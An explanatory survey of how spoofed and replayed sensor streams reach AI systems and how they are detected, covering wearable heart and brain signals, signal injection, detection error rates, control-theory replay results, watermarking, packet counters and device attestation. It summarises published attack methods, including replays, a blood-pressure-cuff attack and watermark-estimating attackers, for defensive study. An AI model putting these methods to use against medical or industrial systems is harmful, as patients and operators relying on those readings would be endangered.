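# Detecting Spoofed and Replayed Sensor Data Fed to AI Systems

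## What a false sensor stream is and how a defence is judged

Sensor spoofing means deliberately giving a system measurements that do not reflect what its sensor should be measuring at that moment. Many AI systems act on sensor data. Smartwatches check the pulse for signs of an irregular heartbeat, headsets turn brain activity into commands for a wheelchair, and factories control machinery using temperature and pressure readings. The software receives a sensor stream, which is a time-ordered series of numbers, and has no other access to the body or machine being measured. In the simplest kind of spoofing, called replay, an attacker plays back a genuine earlier recording as if it were current.

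Encryption and access control are meant to keep false data out, but detection is designed on the assumption that some will get in. A detector examines the stream, usually in short stretches called windows, and accepts or flags each one.

Much of the research concerns three body signals. The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The photoplethysmogram (PPG) measures the pulse optically. A small lamp lights the skin, and the reflected light dims slightly each time a heartbeat pushes more blood into the vessels. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually from the scalp. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes uses that include fitness tracking, seizure diagnosis, and spelling devices that may be the only way for some paralysed patients to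 communicate.

### From the heartbeat to the model

Two electrodes on the skin pick up a heartbeat as a voltage of a few hundred millionths of a volt. *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding*, a study of heart rhythm in crowded classrooms, used a chest device whose specifications show roughly how this voltage becomes data. An amplifier multiplies the voltage by 100, and filters remove most of the signal below 0.5 or above 40 cycles a second. A digitiser then samples the signal 100 times a second and rounds each sample to one of 4,096 levels. At 70 beats a minute, each heartbeat becomes about 86 whole numbers. The device's firmware, its built-in software, sends them by Bluetooth at 1,200 bits a second.

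From there the numbers usually travel to a phone and on to a server. *Fully Screen-Printed and Gentle-to-Skin Wet ECG Electrodes with Compact Wireless Readout* describes a system in which a phone app draws the waveform and forwards it to cloud storage, where an AI model might later analyse it. Some designs discard most of the signal before that point. *An Edge AI Approach for Low-Power, Real-Time Atrial Fibrillation Detection* describes a prototype with a chip that finds the heartbeats and outputs the intervals between them, which the AI checks for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. A detector that receives only those intervals cannot test the shape of the wave.

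False data can enter in front of the sensor, in the analogue wiring, or in software.

When an attack takes place in front of the sensor, the electronics correctly measure a false input. In *Physical Noninvasive Attacks on Photoplethysmogram by Computer Controlled Blood Pressure Cuff*, Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues (2023) squeezed volunteers' upper arms so that some pulse beats never reached the wrist. They tested five models of smartwatch on seven people at rest and five after exercise, and the displayed heart rate fell below the true one in both conditions. An attacker can also replace the body with a recording. In *Broken Hearted*, Eberz, Patané and colleagues (2017) played recorded heart signals to the electrodes of the Nymi Band, a wristband that recognises its owner by ECG. Recordings from the band itself succeeded 81% of the time. Recordings from other devices succeeded 43% of the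 time, or 62% after the researchers transformed them to resemble the band's output. The drop from 81% to 43% is interesting for the defence because it means the measuring device leaves a mark on the signal.

The analogue wiring carries a weak voltage from the sensing element to the digitiser, and anything that adds to that voltage becomes part of the measurement. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes the effect of signal injection attacks as a mismatch between the physical property and its digitised version. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, trace the mismatch to two causes. A component may respond to the right kind of energy outside its intended range, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound, or it may respond to the wrong kind of energy, as when a wire acts as an antenna. An oscillation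 too fast for the digitiser's sampling rate also reappears in the data as a slower one.

The range of such interference depends heavily on the setting. *Ghost Talk*, a 2013 USSLab project, found that radio interference of under 10 watts could stop implanted heart devices from pacing, or make them deliver shocks, at one to two metres in open air. With the device and its leads in salt water, a stand-in for the human body, the range fell to about 5 centimetres. Other researchers have injected false signals into EEG equipment by radio.

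Software here means everything after the digitiser: firmware, radio link, network and storage. McAfee's *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* describes a 2018 test in which the security company's researchers changed a patient's heart-rate reading between a bedside monitor and the central station where staff watch many patients at once. The equipment dated from around 2004, but several local hospitals confirmed that they still used those models. The attack needed access to the same network, and the bedside screen still showed the true values. A product can also ship with a weakness. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warned of a hidden access route through which an outsider could take over a monitor and corrupt its data. The agency knew of no incident or injury. The manufacturer's eventual patch removed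 the monitors' networking functions. Fraudsters use the same kind of opening in cameras to feed prepared video into online identity checks.

The protections that work depend on where the false data enters. If the sensor chip cryptographically signs each reading, a change made on the network can be detected, but the chip will also sign a reading of a false voltage at its electrodes. Yoshida and colleagues say of their cuff that the attack is hard to detect even with strong security in the hardware, the network and the cloud, because the wrong value exists before any of them handles it.

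### Kinds of false data, and what a check can establish

A replay uses a recording of the person whose data the system expects. Another person's signal is also genuine, and it may even be live, as when a fitter friend wears the tracker on a run. To make an altered signal, the attacker takes a real measurement and adds an offset or a slow drift, or stretches its timing so that the heart appears to beat more slowly. A synthetic signal comes from a formula or a generative model rather than a body. Unnisa, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Threats and Mitigation Strategies for Electroencephalography-Based Person Authentication*, count synthetic EEG among the main threats to systems that identify people by their brain signals.

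Papers define "replay" and "spoofing" differently. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on hospital heart recordings, uses "replay" for recordings from the same patient or a different one. It uses "spoofing" only for values outside a plausible range, and "false data injection" for alterations within that range.

Against any of these, a defence can try to answer three separate questions.

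A distribution check tests whether a signal is plausible by comparing the values in a window, or features such as their spread and rhythm, with those of genuine data in general.

A profile-consistency test checks whether a stream comes from its claimed source by comparing it with the recorded history of one person or device. A noise fingerprint, a pattern in a sensor's small random errors, can help identify the individual device.

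Sensor data are fresh if they were measured now, not earlier. A system can test for freshness by refusing data it has already received, or by sending out a random signal and looking for the response in the measurements.

| False data | Plausible? | From the claimed source? | Fresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the wearer's own recording | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another person's live signal | Yes | No | Yes |
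| Live genuine signal, altered | If the change is small | Largely | Largely |
| Synthetic signal | If the generator is good | Only if it imitates the wearer | No |

Replay is hard to detect because it passes the first two tests almost by definition. The recording is a real human heartbeat, and it comes from the right person. Only its date would reveal the replay, but a heartbeat does not show when it was recorded.

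Biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies, has a related idea called liveness. Unnisa and colleagues cite the 2023 definition from the standards body ISO, under which a liveness test should determine whether a sample comes from a living subject present at the point of capture. They split this into two goals, confirming that the person is alive and that the system captured the sample just then, and find that EEG research had implemented only one. Showing that the person is alive does not show that the sample is new, because a replayed recording also came from a living person.

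The cuff attack fits the table badly. The light reflected from the wrist is a current measurement of the right person, and a slow pulse is a plausible one. Only the heart rate that the watch infers from it is false. A model from Ugwuabonyi and Perkins helps to sort this out. They write each measurement as

x = f(S, ε)

where S is the patient's actual state, ε is the sensor's noise, and f describes how the sensor turns one into the other. A real medical event changes S, so every sensor on the patient should register it, each with its own delay. An attack replaces x and leaves S alone, so a second, untouched sensor will disagree with the first. A coherence test looks for that disagreement, for instance between the electrical heartbeat and the pulse that should follow it. The cuff changes the body, but only in one arm, and a sensor on the other arm or the chest would still pick up the missing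 beats. The weakness of the idea is that a detached sensor breaks the agreement as well, and an attacker who controls both streams can keep them consistent.

### Who attacks, and what they know

Outsiders may want to harm a patient or disrupt a hospital. A physician who advised McAfee thought that false heart rhythms at the central station could lead to longer stays and unnecessary drugs. An impostor wants to unlock something that belongs to someone else, as with the wristband. Criminals may also want money. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review of security for brain devices, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) expect criminals to block brain stimulators or prostheses and demand payment, though this would involve disabling a device more than falsifying its data.

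The attacker can also be the wearer. Yoshida and colleagues point to Sumitomo Life's Vitality, an insurance programme in Japan that turns exercise data from phones and wearables into points towards lower premiums. A customer who wants the discount without exercising is better placed to fake the data than any outsider, because they already wear the device, can record as much of their own genuine signal as they like, and own the account. Passwords and encryption do little to stop them because they are an authorised user.

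What attackers know about the defence matters as much as what they can access. At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacker chooses the false data in advance and never adjusts them. Most laboratory tests work this way, including the one by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, who explicitly exclude attackers who query the detector.

An attacker at the middle level can see whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt. Wu and colleagues call a version of this a black-box attack, in which someone buys a commercial device, feeds it inputs, watches the outputs, and uses them to train an imitation model for preparing false data. They consider it the most realistic case. Xiao and colleagues note that even without an official verdict, attackers can read success or failure from an indicator light or from how the system behaves. Seeing whether a wristband unlocks gives an attacker the same information.

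A fully informed attacker, such as an insider, knows the detector's design and internal parameters. Designers use this case to find out how much damage an attack could do at worst. Other attackers have only partial knowledge from leaks, such as some of the training data.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence or can query it, and adjusts the attack accordingly. Such an attacker can always use the fixed attack if nothing else works better, so a detector's score against fixed attacks is a best case. The sensors an attacker controls also matter, separately from what the attacker knows. Someone who knows nothing about the detector but controls both of a patient's heart sensors may do better than an expert who controls one.

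### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each window a suspiciousness score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine data that the detector flags. The false-acceptance rate is the share of false data it misses, so a detector that catches 20% of attacked windows has a false-acceptance rate of 80%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the false-acceptance rate.

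Ugwuabonyi and Perkins use the abbreviation FAR for the false alarm rate, but in biometrics it normally means the false acceptance rate. They also cite a figure of up to 86% for false alarms in intensive care. That figure is the share of alarms that are false, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of genuine data that sets off an alarm.

Two measures summarise a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and false-acceptance rates are equal. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random attacked window above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

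A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless. Suppose one detector scores 80% of attacked windows above every genuine window and cannot tell the other 20% from genuine data. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it can catch that 80% without any false alarms. A second detector scores 10% of genuine windows above every attacked window, perhaps because the wearer was moving, and ranks the rest correctly. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but it catches no attacks until its threshold is low enough to flag that 10% of genuine windows. That would be too many false alarms for a device that runs all day, so only the first detector is worth using there.

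### Why most alerts are false

A day contains 8,640 ten-second windows. Suppose an attacker falsifies ten minutes of it, or 60 windows, and the detector catches 20% of attacked windows with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It then raises 12 true alerts and 429 false ones (5% of the 8,580 genuine windows), so under 3% of its 441 alerts are true.

In general, if a is the share of windows that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

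share of alerts that are true = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f)

When a is below 1%, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. Even a detector with an equal error rate of 5%, which would catch 57 of the 60 windows, would produce alerts that are true only about 12% of the time. To make half of the alerts true at 20% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.14%, or one genuine window in 715.

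These assumptions favour the detector. The best detector that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tried on replays caught 20.2% of them, with its threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, twice the rate in the example. The assumed rate of one attack a day is also high. If an attack happened on only one day a year, about one alert in 13,000 would be true, and on all the other days the wearer would get a false alert every three minutes and twenty seconds on average.

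Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 would still need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts would be true. He expected the person on duty to soon learn to ignore the alerts, including the true ones.

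A detector can do better by judging several windows together. In the example, a ten-minute attack produces 12 flags on average and ten genuine minutes produce 3, which would separate the two quite well if the detector's errors were independent from one window to the next. I would not count on that in a wearable, because a loose electrode can trigger a long run of false flags, and a replay that looks normal in one window will probably look normal in the next fifty-nine. Combining windows may also not help at a login screen, where an impostor may need only one.

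## What mathematics shows about detecting replayed measurements

How false data differ from genuine data determines whether a long record is easier to judge than a single window. Mathematicians treat detection as a choice between two probability distributions: p, which describes the measurements a system receives in normal operation, and q, which describes those it receives under attack. The detector must determine from one record which distribution produced it. Some limits then hold for every possible detector.

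### The most that any test can achieve

A detector is in effect a list of the records that set off its alarm. Its detection rate is the probability of that list under q, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of the same list under p. The gap between the two rates is widest when the list contains exactly those records that are more probable under q than under p. This widest gap is the total variation distance:

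TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(y) − q(y)| dy

The total variation distance between the distribution p of genuine measurements and the distribution q of replayed ones is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they never overlap. No detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) derive this limit in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the standard result that the best tests compare the ratio q/p with a threshold. The limit applies to neural networks as well as simple rules.

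Suppose a monitor measures a steady pulse whose true rate is known, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one beat per minute. An attacker adds 0.2 beats per minute to every reading. For a single reading, the total variation distance between genuine and altered data is 0.08, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 13% of attacks. The distance rises to 0.68 for 100 readings and 0.95 for 400, because averaging shrinks the random error but not the offset.

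Total variation is hard to compute for long records, so most of the theory uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead:

D(q‖p) = ∫ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] dy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is the average, over attacked data, of the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probability under attack and its probability in normal operation. It adds up over independent readings, so the pulse offset, which contributes 0.02 per reading, gives a divergence of 2 after 100 readings. The total variation distance is at most √(1 − e^(−D)).

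Over long records, the divergence determines the speed of detection. If a detector must keep its share of missed attacks below a fixed level, then by the Chernoff-Stein lemma the lowest false-alarm rate it can achieve falls roughly as e^(−kD), where k is the number of readings and D is the divergence per reading. At a divergence of 0.02 per reading, cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 1,000 takes about 350 readings. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) caution in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short records, and a ten-second window of heartbeats is a short record.

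A replay can leave both quantities at zero. If the attacker made the recording under current conditions, the replayed stretch has the same distribution as a genuine one, so a longer stretch does not make the replay easier to detect. A detector that had kept the original data could still notice the repeat.

### Two meanings of "epsilon-stealthy"

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can achieve a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. Even the best detector then does no better than random guessing, because the measurements have the same distribution with and without the attack. Few attacks meet this standard, so the theory also includes a graded version, ε-stealthiness, which the literature defines in two ways.

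Bai and colleagues consider any detector that keeps its share of missed attacks below a fixed level. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no such detector's false-alarm rate can fall faster than e^(−εk) in the long run. Apart from a technical condition, this means a divergence of at most ε per measurement.

In later work, Khazraei and colleagues define an attack as ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε at any time. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) uses the same definition. A divergence of at most log(1/(1 − ε²)) over the whole record guarantees that an attack is ε-stealthy.

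The choice of definition determines whether the pulse offset counts as stealthy. Under the 2017 definition, it remains ε-stealthy with ε = 0.02 indefinitely, even though after 400 readings a detector can catch 98% of such attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Under the later definition with ε = 0.1, it is stealthy for one reading but not for two. The later definition is more useful for a monitor that runs all day, because an attack that meets it must keep evidence from accumulating over time.

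The amount of harm a stealthy attacker can do also depends on what they control. In Bai and colleagues' model, the attacker replaces the commands sent to a machine and leaves the sensors alone. A strictly stealthy attack of this kind cannot worsen the controller's estimates. With one sensor and ε = 0.02, their bound allows the squared prediction error to grow by at most 31% of the normal variance, which is a large increase for such a small ε. An attacker who rewrites the sensor data can do more harm. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic give conditions under which such an attacker can push an unstable machine, one that needs constant correction to stay under control, out of its safe region while ε stays close to zero.

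### A detector built on predictions

An engineer rarely knows q in advance, so a practical detector tests whether the data fit p. The usual one in industrial control compares each measurement with a prediction. It starts from a model of the machine:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

Here x is the state of the machine at step k, such as the temperature of a tank. The command is u, such as a heater setting, and y is the sensor's measurement. Random disturbances are w, and sensor noise is v. A describes how the state at one step affects the state at the next, B how the command changes the state, and C how the measurement depends on the state. A, B and C are matrices when there are several states, commands or sensors.

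At every step the controller and its detector do the following.

1. They predict the new state from the last estimate and the last command, and from that the next measurement.
2. They subtract the prediction from the measurement that arrives. The difference is the residual.
3. They correct the estimate by K times the residual. K, the gain of a Kalman filter, weighs the precision of the sensor against that of the prediction.
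4. They compute the next command as L times the estimate, with L chosen to minimise a running cost.
5. They square the residual, divide it by its normal variance, and add up the results over the last T steps. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the alarm goes off.

In normal operation with Gaussian noise, the sum in the last step follows a chi-square distribution with mT degrees of freedom, where m is the number of sensors. The designer of this chi-square detector can therefore look up the threshold for any desired false-alarm rate.

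### Why a replay gets past it

In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Mo and Sinopoli studied an attacker who records all the sensors for a while and later feeds the recording to the controller while sending harmful commands to the machine. The attacker does not need to know A, B or C. Mo later co-wrote a survey that restates the result: Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, show that everything depends on one matrix,

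𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC)

where I is the identity matrix. If 𝒜 is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any starting vector to zero, the detection rate falls back to the false-alarm rate. If 𝒜 is unstable, the detection rate goes to one.

Together, steps 1 to 4 above make each predicted state equal to 𝒜 times the previous predicted state, plus a term that depends only on the measurement received. The replayed measurements are the same as the recorded ones, so these terms cancel when we subtract the old predictions from the new ones, and the difference is multiplied by 𝒜 at each step. If 𝒜 is stable, the difference shrinks toward zero. The controller's predictions therefore approach those it made during the recording, and its residuals approach the recorded ones, which were normal. This calculation doesn't involve the machine's actual state, so the attacker can do anything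 to that state without changing the residuals.

A mismatch at the start of the replay may still set off the alarm. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, point out that an attacker can avoid this, at least in a machine with a repeating cycle, by starting the replay when the current measurements resemble the beginning of the recording. They also consider choosing K and L so that replays make the predictions diverge. That would expose the replay, but it would also let an attacker destabilise the whole system just by playing back old data.

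### Adding a watermark to the commands

To detect replays, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a watermark, a secret random signal that the controller adds to its best command. At each step the controller draws a new value from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance M. It includes this value in its prediction, so the watermark doesn't change the residuals in normal operation.

Under a replay, the prediction contains the effect of the current watermark, while the recording contains the effect of an old one. The two do not cancel. As Liu and colleagues set out, the mean of the normalised squared residual rises from m to

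m + 2·tr(Cᵀ Σ⁻¹ C U), where U = B M Bᵀ + 𝒜 U 𝒜ᵀ

Σ is the covariance of the residual during normal operation, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and U represents the combined effect of recent watermarks on the prediction. The factor of 2 appears because replayed data lacks the new watermark and still contains an old one, and both differences contribute equally.

The price is that the controller now disturbs its own machine. The running cost, a weighted average of squared deviations and squared commands, goes up by

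tr[(V + Bᵀ S B) M]

where V is the weight on the commands and S expresses how costly a deviation in the state is once its later consequences are counted.

### A worked example

The simplest case has one state, one command and one sensor. Let A = B = C = 1, let both noise variances be 1, and let the cost be the average of x² + u².

The variance P of the prediction error then satisfies P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618. The normal variance of the residual is P + 1 = 2.618, and K = 1.618/2.618 = 0.618. S satisfies the same equation, so S = 1.618 and L = −0.618. Therefore A + BL and 1 − KC are both 0.382, and 𝒜 is their product, 0.146. Without a watermark, any mismatch at the start of a replay shrinks to 0.3% of its size in three steps.

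The cost without a watermark is S + P(1 − K) = 1.618 + 0.618 = 2.24. A watermark of variance 1 adds 1 + 1.618 = 2.62, for a total of 4.85. With this watermark, U = 1/(1 − 0.146²) = 1.022, so the mean normalised squared residual under replay rises to 1 + 2 × 1.022/2.618 = 1.78. With a watermark of variance 0.1, both increases are a tenth as large.

The chi-square distribution then gives the share of replays the detector catches. The figures in the table use a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate and exclude the first few steps of the replay.

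| Watermark variance | Control cost | Mean squared residual under replay | Caught from 1 measurement | From 10 | From 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.08 | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| 1 | 4.85 | 1.78 | 14% | 42% | 90% |

(The last two columns treat successive residuals as independent. Under replay neighbouring residuals have a correlation of at most 0.06, so the error is small.)

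The weak watermark adds 12% to the control cost and barely improves detection. The strong one more than doubles the cost and detects replays well only with a fairly long window and a high allowed false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per 1,000 windows, which is closer to what a system needs when attacks are rare, the strong watermark catches about 53% of replays with a window of 50 measurements.

The chi-square detector uses the controller's record of its own watermark only to predict each measurement. Liu and colleagues describe a better test, a Neyman-Pearson detector that also checks whether the residual contains the error that the missing watermark should cause. By their formula, the divergence in this example is 0.23 per measurement for the strong watermark and 0.02 for the weak one. The second figure matches the divergence for the pulse offset of 0.2 beats, so even this test needs hundreds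 of measurements to detect a replay with the weak watermark.

The loss in control performance and the rise in the residual are both proportional to M, so with one command and independent random values the ratio between them is fixed. With several commands, a designer can improve the ratio by choosing how to distribute the randomness among them. Liu and colleagues show that some optimal watermark always puts all of its variance in a single direction, meaning one fixed combination of the commands. Watermarks whose successive values are correlated let the designer also choose the frequency at which the machine responds most usefully. Other schemes reduce the performance loss by switching the watermark on only some of the time.

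### Dynamic and multiplicative watermarks

Satchidanandan and Kumar developed a related method, dynamic watermarking, in which the controller again adds a private random signal to its commands and checks the reported measurements for traces of it. According to the survey, they developed the method for a range of linear systems, including those with several inputs and outputs and those whose state the sensors only partly measure, and extended it to noise that is not normally distributed. They later gave necessary and sufficient conditions on the watermark's statistics for the security guarantee to hold.

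Ferrari and Teixeira proposed a multiplicative watermark that changes the measurements instead of the commands. A filter at each sensor scrambles the measurements before transmission, and a matching filter at the controller restores them. The two filters switch together between secret settings. A recording made under one setting comes out distorted under another, which reveals the replay much as an outdated counter reveals an old message in a cryptographic protocol. Control performance does not suffer while the filters are synchronised. The method fails if the attacker replays the recording while the same setting is in use, and it requires both ends to share the secret schedule.

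### Machines that are not linear

Few real machines obey linear equations exactly. Chen and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear machines and found the same weakness. If the estimator's output depends in the long run only on the data it receives, and not on its starting point, a replay brings the residuals back to their normal range.

Exact formulas for the effect of a watermark are hard to obtain in this setting, so Chen and colleagues use bounds. They calculate the minimum distance that two different watermarks must create between the predicted measurements, which determines how visible a replay is. They also calculate the most a watermark can move the machine's output, which determines how much it disrupts normal operation. If the smallest possible alarm signal under replay is larger than the largest possible one in normal operation, a threshold between them produces no false alarms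 and no misses. This requires noise with a known upper limit and a command that affects the measurement immediately, either on its own or through an artificial channel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the older exact formulas can perform better for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

The researchers simulated a robot arm with a single link, with a replay starting after 70 seconds. Without a watermark, the alarm never went off. They also ran 1,000 simulations for each of several designs. With a watermark that switched randomly between two values every tenth of a second, and a loose limit on the disturbance, the detector caught every replay, after 1.2 seconds on average. With a tighter limit, it caught 69.5%, after 13 seconds. Redesigning the controller and the estimator together with the watermark raised that rate to 99.6% and cut the delay to 6 seconds. This is a much larger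 improvement than the linear example suggests is possible from adjusting the watermark alone, but it comes from one simulated arm and an attacker who knew nothing about the watermark.

A periodic watermark would be a mistake because an attacker's recording, replayed a whole number of periods later, would contain exactly the trace the controller checks for.

### An attacker who learns the watermark

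The watermark has to reach the machine as part of the command, often over the same network that carries the measurements. Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro (2017), in *On the use of watermark-based schemes to detect cyber-physical attacks*, studied an attacker who reads both the commands and the measurements. By observing how the measurements respond to the commands, this attacker learns to separate the watermark from the rest of the command and estimate its effect. The attacker can then add the estimated effect of the current watermark to an old recording.

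They tested this in 200 simulations of a simplified chemical plant, measuring the share of the attack during which the alarm was on. The median share was above 0.9 for a plain replay, but about 0.2 when the attacker estimated the watermark. They also proved that the chi-square detector fails entirely if the estimate is exact. The proof is similar to that of the replay theorem. The current watermark and the attacker's copy of it cancel, and the remainder decays because 𝒜 is stable.

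In response, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues proposed a multi-watermark, which switches periodically between several random processes with different means and variances so that the signal would change before the attacker could estimate it accurately. In simulations and on a laboratory testbed, this detected the attacker described above, who learns only how outputs follow inputs. It was less effective against an attacker who fits the machine's equations, because those stay the same when the watermark changes. According to Liu and colleagues, the group later proved that another scheme, which uses controllers located at the machine, can detect both kinds of attacker.

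I think the attack shows a limit of secrecy more than of the mathematics of watermarks. The 2009 theorem assumes an attacker who replays measurements without using the current commands. An attacker who can read the commands and model the machine well enough can make the two distributions match again, and then no test on the measurements can tell them apart.

### What the theorems assume

The exact results hold for a linear machine with fixed, known parameters and normally distributed noise, running in a steady state. Liu and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the parameters while it generates the watermark, and prove that it converges to the optimal design. But the proof requires a stable machine and a learning period free of attacks. In their simulation, the replay began only after 10,100 steps.

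Many of the guarantees are also asymptotic, meaning they hold only in the limit as the record grows. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, try to avoid several of these assumptions. Their test compares each measurement with a weighted average of the most recent ones, using the known dynamics of the controlled machine. The designer needs only an upper bound on the size of the noise and no model of the attack, and the error bounds hold for finite records. But the bound on false alarms covers only attackers who act intermittently, and the bound on misses covers only disturbances above a certain size. I don't expect the test to help much against a long replay, because after the first few samples each replayed value follows from the previous ones exactly as in genuine data.

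Body signals fit these assumptions badly. A heart cannot be described by a few known, fixed parameters, and its rhythm changes with sleep, exercise and mood. Better models might reduce that problem, but a heart monitor would still have no way to watermark the heart. An ECG device only records. It sends no command to which a controller could add a random signal, so B is zero in the formulas. U is then also zero, and the residual under replay stays at its normal level however large M is.

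A multiplicative watermark does not need a command, so a wearable could apply one to its data after the digitiser. The watermark would expose an old recording inserted later on the network, provided the secret setting had changed. It would not detect a recording played to the electrodes, and neither would a signature from the sensor chip. An optical pulse sensor supplies its own light, so it could also vary the brightness at random and look for the same variation in the reflection. This would test the path between lamp and detector without having to influence the heart.

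## Rejecting repeated data: counters, signatures and near-duplicate search

Statistical tests cannot detect replayed data with the same distribution as genuine data, but a receiver can still detect the repeat if it keeps a record of what it has accepted. It can use message numbers or search the data for copies.

### Numbering the messages

A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key it shares with the receiver. The receiver repeats the computation. If the tags differ, someone without the key has altered or invented the message. The tag alone doesn't stop a replay, because an old message still carries its valid tag. The sender therefore has to include a value that changes every time, such as a counter, the time, or a random number that the receiver has just chosen.

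IPsec, a family of protocols that protects internet traffic packet by packet, uses a counter. The IETF's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (2005) specifies that the first packet under a new key is numbered 1 and each later packet gets the next number. The tag covers both the number and the contents. Packets can arrive out of order, so the receiver can't require each one to have the next number. Instead it keeps an anti-replay window, a range of recent packet numbers ending at the highest that has passed the tag check. This window is unrelated to the windows of signal that a detector evaluates. For each arriving packet, the receiver does the following.

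1. It discards the packet if its number is below the range.
2. It discards the packet if its number is in the range and has already arrived.
3. It checks the tag, and discards the packet if the tag is wrong.
4. It marks the number as received and, if this is the highest number so far, moves the range up.

The standard requires a range of at least 32 numbers and recommends 64. With a range of only four, a short sequence would go like this:

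| Arriving packet | Decision | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | Accept: new, with valid tags | 1–4 |
| 3, delayed | Accept: in the range and new | 1–4 |
| 4, replayed | Reject: already received | 1–4 |
| 7 | Accept: new highest number | 4–7 |
| 3, replayed | Reject: below the range | 4–7 |
| 90, forged | Reject: wrong tag | 4–7 |
| 6, delayed | Accept: in the range and new | 4–7 |

The receiver must check the tag before moving the range. Otherwise, the forged packet would move the range to 87–90, and the receiver would reject every genuine packet numbered below 87.

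The counter can cause problems for small sensors. A sender must never reuse a number under the same key, and at 100 packets a second a 32-bit counter runs out after 497 days. The standard offers a 64-bit version. It advises against using replay protection with manually set keys, and requires anyone who does so to ensure that the counter keeps its value through a reboot. A cheap sensor with a factory-set key and a counter that restarts whenever the battery dies would not meet that requirement. The standard also provides no method for several senders that share one key, as a set of body sensors might.

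Timestamps and challenges deal with freshness more directly. Sohankar Esfahani (2021), in *Brain-based Authentication Systems and Brain Liveness Problem*, a doctoral thesis, writes the requirement as

|x − t| ≤ ε

where x is the time of the measurement, t is the time the system expects (usually now), and ε is the tolerance. A timestamp supplies x, provided the receiver can trust the sensor's clock. A fitness band that uploads its data once a night needs a tolerance of many hours, and within those hours the receiver still needs a counter to catch repeats. With a challenge, the receiver sends a random number and the device includes it in the next tag, so the device must have computed that tag after the challenge arrived. This works only while the two are connected.

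### What a signed sensor proves

These protections cover data only after the sender tags it. If a phone app does the tagging, the phone's owner can insert a recording beforehand, and the app will number and tag it like any other data. Moving the key into the sensor prevents this. The sensor can then sign its readings with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them.

The receiver also needs proof, called device attestation, that the key belongs to a real sensor running the right software. Bagley and colleagues recommend that manufacturers give each unit its own signed credential, and that the unit prove its identity by answering a challenge with its private key. They consider a physical unclonable function stronger still. This is a circuit that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so the factory never has to record the secret. The device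 should also reject any firmware that lacks a valid signature.

An attacker who holds the device may still extract the key. Bagley and colleagues describe researchers who recovered keys from several metres away with consumer radio equipment, by picking up traces of a chip's power consumption in its radio signal. Basic tools for disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses, so that it skips a security check, now cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One defence Bagley and colleagues list is limiting how often a device uses the same secret, which is awkward for a sensor that signs every packet. Products may also implement authentication badly or leave it out.

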